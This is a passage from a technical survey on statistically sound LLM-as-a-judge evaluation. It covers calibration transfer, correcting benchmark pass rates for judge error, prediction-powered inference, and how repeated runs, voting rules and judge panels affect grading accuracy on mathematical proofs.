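Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a correction fitted in one domain works in another. They used 40 questions from each of eight domains, including mathematics, programming, reading comprehension and summarisation. A small model answered the questions, and judges stated the probability that each answer was correct. Automatic checks determined whether each answer was correct, though only approximately for summarisation and one of the factual tests.

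The main experiment used eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. For every ordered pair of domains, the team fitted a correction on 24 answers from the first and tested it on 24 from the second, which gave 448 transfers. It also fitted corrections on 16 other answers from the second domain. Adding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and repeating the main experiment with a different generator, brought the total to 1,176 transfers.

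Besides isotonic regression, Afrin and Shihab tested two formulas that adjust the log-odds of a probability *s*, log(*s*/(1 − *s*)). *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a number *T* and converts the result back into a probability. With *T* = 3, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.73. *Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also raise or lower all the probabilities.

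These are the average Brier scores in the main experiment, and the share of transfers in which the correction made the score worse:

| Correction | Fitted on | Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.414 | – |
| Temperature scaling | One other domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | One other domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | One other domain | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | All other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
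| Temperature scaling | 16 answers from the new domain | 0.243 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 answers from the new domain | 0.278 | 12% |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression can learn how often answers are correct in the first domain, and this rate may be different in the second. Suppose most answers in the first domain are wrong, and Platt scaling learns to divide the log-odds by 3 and subtract 2. A probability of 0.95 then becomes 0.27, which is a bad estimate if most answers in the second domain are right. Temperature scaling only moves probabilities towards or away from 0.5, so it can't turn a probability above 0.5 into one below it.

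But always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, and only one of the corrections in the table beat that, by 0.007. For these weak judges, most of the benefit may come from making extreme probabilities less extreme.

Brier scores worsened more for the stronger judges when Platt scaling was fitted on another domain. The average score of the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters rose from 0.299 to 0.317, with 55% of the transfers making it worse, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0.232 to 0.284. Fitting Platt scaling on 16 answers from the new domain instead lowered both scores to about 0.18 and never made Sonnet's worse. Each test had only 24 answers, so the averages are more reliable than any single transfer.

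The difference between two domains in how often answers are correct is not enough to predict when a correction will fail. In the main experiment, this difference had a correlation of only 0.25 with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and with the second generator the correlation was 0.09. Afrin and Shihab also give an example that shows why. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.75, and these probabilities are exactly right in the first domain. In the second domain, the answers given 0.25 are correct 75% of the time and those given 0.75 are correct 25% of the time. In each domain, half of all answers are correct, but in the second the judge's probabilities are all off by 0.5.

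The judge's uncorrected Brier score on the 16 labeled answers from the new domain was a more reliable warning sign, and it remained reliable with the second generator. But fitting a new correction is usually a better use of those labels.

A better Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions either. When Afrin and Shihab accepted every answer with a probability of at least 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on the other domains reduced the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%. The average loss, counting each answer that wasn't accepted as half an error, rose from 0.507 to 0.728. After correcting a judge's scores, we therefore need to choose the pass mark again, using graded solutions from the domain where we'll use the judge.

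## Correcting a benchmark result for the judge's errors

Calibration adjusts individual grades, but a benchmark usually reports one number per generator, such as the share of its solutions that are correct. The judge's errors shift this pass rate, and grading more solutions doesn't remove the shift. To estimate and correct the shift, we need a small set of solutions that people as well as the judge have graded.

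Suppose a generator writes 1,000 proofs and 500 of them are correct. The judge passes 90% of the correct proofs (its *sensitivity*, another name for recall) and fails 70% of the incorrect ones (its *specificity*). It therefore passes 450 correct proofs and 150 incorrect ones, so the observed pass rate is 0.6 instead of 0.5.

In general, let *θ* be the true rate, *p* the observed rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The judge passes a share $q_1$ of the correct solutions and a share $1-q_0$ of the incorrect ones, so

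$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Solving for *θ* gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

In the example, this is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They point out that the judge in this example overstates true rates below 0.75 and understates those above it. A true rate of 0.2 becomes 0.42, and 0.9 becomes 0.84. A real difference of 10 points between two generators therefore shrinks to 6 points.

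The formula can't account for missed defects when the judge reports none. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge checking conversations with transaction agents found no defects in one batch, although people confirmed 23. When the observed rate is zero, the corrected rate is zero or negative, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate has two sources of random error. The judge has graded only a sample of the solutions the generator could write, and the estimates of sensitivity and specificity come from a limited number of human grades. Lee and colleagues combine both in the variance:

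$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

Here *n* is the number of solutions that only the judge graded, and the human-graded set has $m_0$ incorrect solutions and $m_1$ correct ones. For the judge in the example, with *n* = 1,000 and 100 human-graded solutions of each kind, the 95% interval is 0.50 ± 0.10. If we ignored the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity, we would report ± 0.05. If the judge graded a million more solutions, the interval would narrow only to ± 0.09.

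Lee and colleagues also add one right and one wrong verdict to the counts behind each error rate. If a judge passed 20 out of 20 correct proofs, its estimated sensitivity would otherwise be exactly 1, with no uncertainty. The adjustment lowers the estimate to 21/22, or about 0.95.

According to the paper, about 200 human grades are enough for an interval with a total width under 0.1. This figure comes from an example with an observed rate of 0.3, where the corrected rate is 0 and the interval can't extend any lower. At an observed rate of 0.6, the formula requires about 640 human grades for the same width, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of solutions.

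The variance formula also shows how to divide the human grading. If most solutions are correct, the sensitivity term has the larger weight, so it pays to grade more correct solutions. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot set of, for example, 10 correct and 10 incorrect solutions, then aim for

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1}\approx\left(\frac1p-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}.$$

With the same judge, an observed rate of 0.84 and 200 human grades, the best split is about 150 correct solutions and 50 incorrect ones. This reduces the human-graded set's contribution to the margin of error by about 16% compared with an equal split. With an observed rate of 0.6, the best split is nearly equal. The best split is hard to arrange because graders don't know which solutions are correct until they have graded them.

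*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, and the researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. To get an interval, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time redrawing both the papers and the two rates.

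Corrected differences between two groups are even less certain. In one comparison in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correction reduced a difference of 0.113 to 0.032, with an interval from −0.146 to 0.197. The corrected result is compatible with an effect in either direction, even though the uncorrected difference looked like a clear effect.

### Prediction-powered inference

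*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average over many solutions and adds the average difference between the human and judge grades on a smaller set:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat y_i+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j-\hat y_j),$$

where $\hat y$ is a judge's grade, *y* is a human grade and *m* is the number of human-graded solutions. This also works for marks out of 7, as in the earlier example where an average of 4.1 became 3.2.

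If the judge is poor, the differences between its grades and the human grades can vary more than the human grades themselves, and PPI then makes the estimate worse. A later version, PPI++, multiplies all the judge's grades by a number *λ*. With *λ* = 0 the estimate is the human average, and with *λ* = 1 it is the original PPI. The best *λ* is closer to 0 when the judge is less informative.

We can compare the methods on the earlier example. Suppose people grade 200 randomly chosen proofs from the generator, half of which turn out to be correct, and the judge alone grades another 1,000:

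| Method | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.60 ± 0.03 |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 0.50 ± 0.10 |
| Human grades alone | 0.50 ± 0.07 |
| PPI | 0.50 ± 0.07 |
| PPI++ with the best *λ* | 0.50 ± 0.06 |

Correcting a result with the judge's sensitivity and specificity can be less precise than using the human grades alone. Lee and colleagues show that if the two rates are equal, both must be above about 85% before the correction can be more precise. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

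In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples PPI is more precise than the correction with sensitivity and specificity, unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, using 41 to 49 human votes for each pair of chatbots. The 90% intervals had an average width of 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with sensitivity and specificity. But by the usual formula, the human votes alone would give widths of about 0.23 to 0.26, so these judges don't seem to have helped.

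The older correction's one advantage is that it can use a graded set whose share of correct solutions differs from the new generator's. Suppose 80% of the solutions in an old graded set are correct. The example judge passes 78% of the set, 2 points too few, so PPI would raise the new generator's observed rate from 0.60 to 0.62. The correction with sensitivity and specificity recovers the true rate of 0.50.

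PPI therefore needs human grades for a random sample of the solutions being evaluated. LMCA is unsuitable because its creators deliberately included some critiques that judges disagreed about. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of PPI to AI evaluation assume that earlier results don't influence which items people grade, though newer versions relax this assumption.

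### A test on search results

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026), a paper from Amazon, used PPI++ to estimate what share of a search engine's top four results were relevant. On a public dataset, an estimate from 30 human-labelled queries had a standard error of 4.45 percentage points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's labels for 300 more queries reduced it to 3.45, about what 50 human-labelled queries would achieve. The effect of adding 60,000 more queries is unclear, because the paper gives a standard error of 3.50 in one table and 4.45 in another.

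They then compared a shopping service's existing search with two systems that rewrite customers' queries. People labelled results for 100 queries, and Sonnet labelled results for another 8,400. These are the estimated shares of relevant results, with a baseline that Divekar and Majumder altered for confidentiality:

| System | Sonnet alone | Humans alone | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing search | 82.0% | 61.1% | 55.3% |
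| First rewriting system | 84.0% | 65.7% | 60.3% |
| Second rewriting system | 84.3% | 63.6% | 59.4% |

The corrected figures are lower than the human ones because Sonnet gave the 100 human-labelled queries higher scores than the other 8,400. This suggests that the search engine happened to do unusually well on those 100.

In a trial with customers, daily sales rose by 4.07% with the first rewriting system and 1.74% with the second. The corrected estimates had ranked the systems in this order, while estimates from Sonnet alone had not. But the 100 human-labelled queries had also given this order on their own, so the trial is not evidence that the correction improved the decision.

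### Error rates that depend on the generator

Correcting a new generator's results with old human grades is only safe if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new generator's solutions as on the old one's. Suppose the example judge's specificity is 0.5 on the new generator's proofs, because their mistakes are harder to spot. The same observed rate of 0.6 then means a true rate of (0.6 + 0.5 − 1)/(0.5 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.25. Using the old specificity of 0.7 would give 0.5, twice the true rate.

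Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind on questions from MMLU-Pro. Mistral Large judged answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology, its *J* was 0.094 for Gemma's answers and 0.382 for Qwen's. These are the estimates of how much more accurate Gemma was than Qwen:

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
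| True difference | +0.003 | +0.048 |
| Judge alone | −0.046 | −0.127 |
| Same error rates for both models | −0.089 | −0.330 |
| Separate error rates | −0.037 | −0.002 |
| PPI++ for each model | −0.009 | +0.149 |

When both models share the same error rates, the corrected difference is the judge's raw difference divided by *J*. This correction can widen the gap between the models but can never change which one comes out ahead. On biology, it gave a 95% interval from −0.493 to −0.194, which excludes zero but puts the wrong model ahead.

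Using separate error rates removed this false confidence, but the interval, from −0.635 to +0.528, was too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the difference, and the true value fell just outside its interval (0.059 to 0.237). Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each model, with intervals, before relying on any correction. This requires human grades for each new generator, at least until there is good evidence that the judge treats different generators alike. Similar values of *J* don't guarantee that models can safely share error rates. On mathematics, the difference in *J* was not statistically significant, but sharing the error rates still produced a false difference between two almost equally accurate models.

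### How many human grades a judge can save

The number of human grades that a judge can save depends on *ρ*, the correlation between its grades and the human ones. If the judge grades an unlimited number of solutions and we use the best *λ*, then *m* human grades are worth as much as

$$\frac{m}{1-\rho^2}$$

human grades without a judge. In the example with a true rate of 0.5, *ρ*² is 0.375, so 125 human grades with the judge's help are as good as 200 without it.

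*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the same rule applies to comparisons between two systems if *ρ* is the correlation between differences in their scores. In its tests on machine translation, 95% intervals based on a language-model judge alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, while PPI's intervals did so close to 95% of the time. Having the two systems translate different texts, rather than the same ones, increased the variance of the PPI estimates by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

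Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for pass/fail grades no unbiased method can do better than this formula. They then asked how large *ρ* can be when the judge is no better than the generator. Let *b* be the share of the generator's solutions that are correct, and *a* the share on which the judge agrees with the human grade. The theorem is that if

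$$0.5\le a\le b,\qquad\text{then}\qquad \rho^2\le\tfrac12.$$

Each human grade is then worth at most two, so the judge can save at most half of them.

High agreement with human grades doesn't by itself show that a judge will save any of them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 solutions are correct and the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. At best, it fails all 100 incorrect solutions and 100 correct ones, so only half of the solutions it fails are incorrect. Then *ρ*² is 0.44, and 100 human grades give the same precision as 180 would without the judge. A judge that passed every solution would also be right 90% of the time, but it would save no human grades.

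The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Both the human and the judge give pass/fail grades. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for PPI when the judge gives a probability instead.
- People grade a random sample of the solutions.
- The method is unbiased and doesn't model how the judge's errors depend on the task.
- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the generator is correct.

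The last assumption is natural if judging a solution is about as hard as producing one. It can fail if the judge has a reference solution, or if mistakes are easier to find than to avoid. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the generator, the limit rises from two to four.

Dorner and colleagues also used real data to calculate the most human labels a judge could save. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, they graded models against another model's answers instead of the answer key. Combined with these grades, each human label was worth less than two labels used alone, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, each label was worth less than two for all six chatbots.

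Judges can currently save more human grading on proofs, because many of the proofs are wrong. In the Open Proof Corpus, 36% of the test proofs are correct, and GPT-5's majority verdict agrees with the human one 90.8% of the time. If GPT-5 is equally accurate on correct and incorrect proofs, using its verdicts makes each human grade as informative as almost three grades without them. If generators improved until 95% of the proofs were correct and GPT-5 kept the same accuracy, each human grade would be as informative as only about 1.4.

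## Spending more computation on each grade

The more closely a judge's grades match human grades, the less human grading we need. We can often improve the match by spending more computation on each grade, without training the judge or rewriting its instructions. The simplest way is to run the judge several times on the same solution and average the grades.

### Averaging repeated runs

In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi and colleagues compared a Nemotron judge with human graders on 90 olympiad proofs. The judge's marks had a correlation of 0.563 with the human marks when taken from one run, and 0.726 when averaged over five runs.

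To see how far this can go, let $r_1$ be the correlation between a single run and the human grades, and let *ρ* now stand for the correlation between two runs of the judge on the same solutions. If one run's grades have a variance of *σ*², the average of *k* runs has a variance of *σ*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)/*k*. Averaging reduces the variance but leaves the covariance with the human grades unchanged, so the correlation becomes

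$$r_k=r_1\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}.$$

The two measured correlations imply that *ρ* is about 0.50. The formula then predicts the correlation for other numbers of runs:

| Runs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human marks | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

No number of runs can take the correlation above $r_1/\sqrt{\rho}$, which is about 0.79 here. Five runs already achieve 70% of the possible gain.

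The formula assumes that all runs have the same variance, the same correlation with the human grades and the same correlation with one another. This is reasonable for repeated runs of one model with one prompt, but not for a mixture of models. The limit of 0.79 is a rough estimate because it is based on 90 proofs. If a typical single run has a correlation of 0.62 with the human grades, and the run in the table was lower by chance, *ρ* is 0.66 and the limit falls to 0.76.

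A similar calculation works for the size of a judge's errors. Part of the squared error varies from run to run, and the rest is the same in every run. Averaging *k* runs divides the varying part by *k*. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, its root mean squared error on ProofBench was 1.273 points for one run and 1.169 for the mean of five. Squaring these figures and solving for the two parts shows that about 80% of a single run's squared error is the same in every run. Averaging unlimited runs would therefore reduce the root mean squared error only to about 1.14.

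The results for mean absolute error are similar. The error averaged 0.981 for a single run and was 0.926 for the median of five runs, so five times the computation reduced it by 6%. Giving o3 the reference solution and marking scheme had reduced it by 43%.

A judge that outputs only a digit may not need repeated runs. If we can read the probability of each digit, as *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* does, we can average the digits weighted by their probabilities. This gives the same result as averaging the grades from unlimited runs, and it takes one pass through the model.

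### Majority votes and single objections

With pass/fail verdicts, the usual equivalent of averaging is a majority vote. A vote makes the judge more consistent, but this helps only on solutions where the judge is usually right. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of noticing an obvious flaw, a 30% chance of noticing a subtle one, and a 2% chance of objecting to a correct proof. If its runs are independent, these are the chances that it rejects each kind of proof under three rules:

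| Proof | One check | Majority of nine | Any objection in nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious flaw | 70% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| Subtle flaw | 30% | 10% | 96% |
| No flaw | 2% | Almost 0% | 17% |

The majority vote catches more of the obvious flaws than a single check does, but fewer of the subtle ones. If the two kinds are equally common, both methods catch half of all flawed proofs.

Voting works well for a judge that is already accurate. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a judge of the same name to decide whether the final answer to a competition problem is correct. On solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition, taking a majority vote over up to 64 runs raised the judge's accuracy from 94.5% to 97.5%. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy levelled off at about 96.0%. The 2025 result is the fairer test because Shi and Jin used the 2024 problems to choose which version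 of the judge to keep. They attribute the remaining mistakes to biases that extra runs can't remove.

For proofs, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that majority voting made almost no difference. They recommend rejecting a proof if any check finds an error. In the simplest version, the judge checks the whole proof several times. Their best version, *progressive* verification, works in stages:

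1. The judge checks the whole proof.
2. If it finds no error, it checks each half closely, with the rest of the proof as context.
3. If both halves pass, it checks each quarter, and so on down to a minimum length.

The process stops as soon as a stage finds an error, so a bad proof often needs only one check. With three stages, a proof gets at most seven checks.

Huang and colleagues tested this on IMO-GradingBench, counting only proofs with full marks as correct. With a single check, GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the correct proofs and rejected about 66% of the flawed ones (calculated from the paper's other figures). With three stages, it accepted 85.0% and rejected 81.6%. The method also improved GPT-5-mini's results more per token than longer reasoning did. Checks of different parts can run at the same time.

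Some of the extra rejections may be right. Huang and colleagues read a sample of the rejected proofs that the dataset counts as correct. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine identified a critical error that the graders had missed, nine identified a minor fault, and two made no sense. The researchers were reviewing their own method, so these figures may be slightly too favorable. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 rejections made no sense. Rejecting a proof after a single objection therefore requires a judge whose objections are usually sound.

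Huang and colleagues point out that the DeepSeekMath-V2 system runs 64 independent checks on each candidate proof. These checks can estimate how often the judge accepts a proof, with a margin of error of at most 12 percentage points. But a rule that rejected a proof after any objection would reject 47% of correct proofs, even if the judge wrongly objected to a correct proof only 1% of the time.

The best voting rule also depends on the direction of the judge's errors. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* ran three cheap judges repeatedly on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. GPT-OSS-120B, which tends to pass too many proofs, agreed with the experts' pass/fail decisions 85.1% of the time in an average run. Taking the majority of three runs gave 84.7% agreement, but passing a proof only if all three runs passed it raised agreement to 88.8%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash,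 which doesn't have this tendency, the majority rule did slightly better than the unanimous rule (90.1% against 89.5%).

### Combining different judges

Different models make different mistakes, so combining them can remove errors that one model makes every time. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi and colleagues averaged the marks from three judges:

| Judge | Correlation with human marks |
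|---|---|
| Nemotron, mean of five runs | 0.726 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one run | 0.742 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one run | 0.766 |
| Average of the three | 0.803 |

Adding one run of each Gemini model to five runs of Nemotron gave a slightly higher correlation than the estimated limit for Nemotron alone. The team also tried fitting weights for the three judges, but these did slightly worse than the simple average on proofs left out of the fitting (0.789), so it kept the average. It didn't test repeated runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which might have done as well as the mixture.

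A mixture doesn't always beat its best member. If two judges' grades are equally spread out, have correlations of $r_a$ and $r_b$ with the human grades, and have a correlation of *c* with each other, their average has a correlation of

$$\frac{r_a+r_b}{\sqrt{2(1+c)}}.$$

For *c* = 0.8, roughly the value between Nemotron and the Gemini models, adding a weaker judge helps only if its correlation is at least 90% of the stronger judge's. For *c* = 0.5, 73% is enough. The ideal second judge is therefore nearly as accurate as the first but makes different mistakes.

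This may explain why Mahdavi and colleagues at Nvidia (not the group behind *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*) found little benefit from averaging different judges' scores to pick the best of eight proofs. The mixtures generally did no better than the best single judge. The exception included a small judge trained on proofs from the same dataset, and that judge probably made different mistakes from the others.

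Several cheap judges may also replace an expensive one. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* compared three cheap open-weight models with two expensive ones, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every judge had a reference solution but no marking scheme. The table shows agreement with the experts' pass/fail decisions on the 200 proofs, and costs at May 2026 prices:

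| Judge | First run | Average of four runs | Cost per 1,000 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 85.1% | $1.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 88.1% | $3.50 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 81.0% | $3.55 |
| Majority of these three | 85.5% | 87.4% | $8.65 |
| Pass only if all three pass | 89.5% | 90.2% | $8.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | – | $162 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default reasoning | 84.0% | – | $35 |

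GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek and the majority vote were all statistically no worse than either expensive model, within a margin of five points. The study ran each expensive model only once, so it can't show how much their results vary between runs.

The unanimous rule looks best in this table, but the idea for it came from examining the results. It was then predicted to do best again on 600 proofs that had not been used to choose the judges or rules. Instead, it tied with the majority vote at 87.3%, slightly below DeepSeek alone at 87.8%.

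The unanimous rule remained stricter than the majority rule on all 1,000 proofs in the benchmark. Experts judged 85.5% of the proofs it passed to be correct, compared with 74.4% for the majority rule. It passed 77.7% of the correct proofs, while the majority rule passed 91.2%. Someone collecting correct proofs as training data would probably prefer the unanimous rule, and someone who needs to keep as many correct proofs as possible would prefer the majority rule.

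A panel is also useful when we don't know which judge is best. Gemma was the worst of the three cheap judges on IMO-GradingBench and the best on ProofBench, while DeepSeek went from best to worst. The majority vote had a Cohen's kappa of 0.711 on the first set and 0.746 on the second, compared with 0.717 and 0.730 for the best single judge on each set. A team with enough graded solutions of its own can find out which judge is best for its task and may not need the panel.

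As with single judges, the same panel has to grade every solution in a comparison. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same proofs 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

### Reasoning for longer

We can have a judge reason for longer before it gives a grade, instead of running it again. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed, and the effect depends on the model and on how much the judge already reasons.

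In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found little benefit from reasoning on LMCA. Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 with reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Both changes are smaller than the margins of error on the individual scores, which were about 0.017.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) reports more favourable results. Writing an analysis first reduced Claude Opus 4.8's error by 23%, but Qwen 3.6-27B's by only 8%. A stronger model may be better at working out whether an objection succeeds, while a weaker one may just write a longer defence of its first impression. Some of Opus's gain may also come from averaging, since each Claude rating was the mean from three analyses.

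*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* found that more reasoning made one model much better at grading proofs but did not help another. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the experts rose from 72% with minimal reasoning to 84% with the most it allows. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.0% both with its default of about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof and with about 10,400. The longer reasoning quadrupled the cost and changed ten of its 200 decisions, correcting as many errors as it introduced.

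These two results conflict less than they seem to, because GPT-OSS started from almost no reasoning, whereas Gemini already reasoned for a page or more by default. The first few thousand tokens of reasoning may help much more than the next eight thousand.

Two other results are harder to interpret because more than the length of the reasoning changed. During the training of Shi and Jin's judge, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 94.5% while its analyses grew longer. But the training also rewarded correct verdicts, so the judge may also have learned to check solutions better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did worse on 300 items from RewardBench than a smaller model they had trained as a judge. This shows that long reasoning doesn't replace training for the task, though it may still help.

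A builder can test whether more reasoning improves a particular judge's grading by having it grade the same set of only 100 or 200 solutions at two reasoning settings. Comparing its two grades for each solution gives a more precise answer than comparing two separate averages.

### Checking the first judgment

A judge can also use extra computation to review what it has written before giving a final grade. Ma and colleagues tried two such procedures. In one, the judge first decides whether the proof is correct and lists its main errors, then uses that list to choose a mark from 0 to 7. In the other, it grades the proof, reflects on its assessment, and gives a final verdict. These staged procedures helped weaker models but made o3 less accurate. Breaking up the task may help a weaker model, but a strong one may already do these steps in its reasoning and become less accurate when an early mistake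 carries over to the next stage.

Liu and colleagues trained a separate model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, as the judge. It writes its own criteria for a question, criticises each response according to them, and scores it from 1 to 10. The team repeats this several times, reordering the responses each time, and adds up each response's scores. The sum has many more possible values than a single score, so ties are rarer.

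The second model reads each judgment and predicts whether it is right. The team then discards the half with the lowest predictions and adds up the remaining scores. Average accuracy on four tests of choosing the best response was:

| Judgments | All scores added | After discarding half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | – |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

Filtering eight judgments worked better than adding up 32 unfiltered ones. With 32 judgments, keeping only the one with the highest prediction gave 71.5%, less than keeping the best half. The filter is apparently better at removing bad judgments than at picking the single best one.

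However, the table overstates the benefit of repetition. The team had to add randomness to the model's choice of words to get different judgments. Without this randomness, a single judgment was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.9% in the table. Using 32 judgments improved on the 69.9% by only 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the filter. Comparisons that measure the benefit of repeated runs should therefore include a single run at its best setting.

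The grading model can also serve as the filter. Mahdavi and colleagues at Nvidia noticed that GPT-OSS-120B often found the mistake in a proof in at least one of several attempts. They had the model compare its own judgments of a proof and choose the best one, then took the majority of five such choices. On 204 proofs from 2025 contests, precision rose from 46.3% to 54.5%, while recall fell from 99.2% to 91.2%. Like rejecting a proof after any objection, this method gives more weight to a minority of judgments that found an error, but it can also ignore a mistaken objection.

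Choosing among judgments didn't help the team pick the best of several proofs. A plausible reason is that the average score already counts errors that only a minority of runs find. If 10 of 32 runs find an error in one proof and none do in another, the second has the higher average, even though both would pass a majority vote.

### Comparing solutions with one another

When there are several solutions to the same task, the judge can compare them instead of scoring each by itself. Which works better varies with the dataset and the model, as a later section explains, but the costs are easy to calculate. For 256 proofs of one problem, the options are:

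| Method | Calls to the judge |
|---|---|
| Score each proof 32 times | 8,192 |
| Compare every pair once | 32,640 |
| Knockout tournament | 255 |
| Knockout down to 16 proofs, then score each 32 times | 752 |

A knockout tournament takes little computation because each comparison eliminates one proof. But a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best proof, and each round has to finish before the next can begin. Mahdavi and colleagues at Nvidia therefore proposed the combination in the last row, which uses little computation on the weaker proofs and repeats the judgment only for the finalists, where small differences matter.

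They chose 32 scores per proof because the benefit levelled off at about that number. That is more than the averaging formula might suggest for marks out of 7, but a pass/fail verdict carries less information than a mark, and choosing between two good proofs requires a precise estimate of how often each passes.

Even the combined method takes a lot of computation. GPT-OSS-120B used about 13,000 to 17,000 tokens per judgment with the team's main prompt, so scoring 16 finalists 32 times takes roughly 6 to 9 million tokens for one problem.

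### Errors that remain

Running the same judge more times removes errors that change from run to run, such as overlooking a gap that it usually notices, but not errors that it makes every time. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, some solutions contained no mathematics, only the prompt repeated for tens of thousands of characters. Nemotron gave such solutions 7 out of 7 in all five runs, once praising a "complete, rigorous synthetic geometry proof".

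The other two judges usually gave these solutions 0, but the average of the three marks was still above 2. Mahdavi and colleagues added a rule that if Nemotron gives the highest mark and the three marks differ by at least 4 points, only Gemini 3.1 Pro's mark counts. The rule applied to 53 of 7,199 solutions. It reduced the correlation with human marks on the 90 test proofs from 0.802 to 0.770, but none of those proofs was empty, so the test couldn't measure the rule's benefit. A graded set used to choose a voting rule should include the strange failures that generators produce.

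Strong judges also repeat their mistakes. Mahdavi and colleagues at Nvidia had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven of them. Taking the majority of five verdicts didn't fix this, and neither did giving GPT-5 a reference solution, even though a much weaker model had written the proofs.

Combining different judges or checking parts of a solution separately can catch some of these repeated errors, but different judges can share a mistake, such as accepting a confident but unproved claim. More computation also doesn't remove the noise in the reference grades. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 proofs on which the unanimous panel and the experts disagreed, without showing it either verdict. GPT-5.5 agreed with the panel on 18 and with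 the experts on 22. Some of the remaining disagreement therefore probably comes from the experts' mistakes or from unclear standards for what a proof may leave out.

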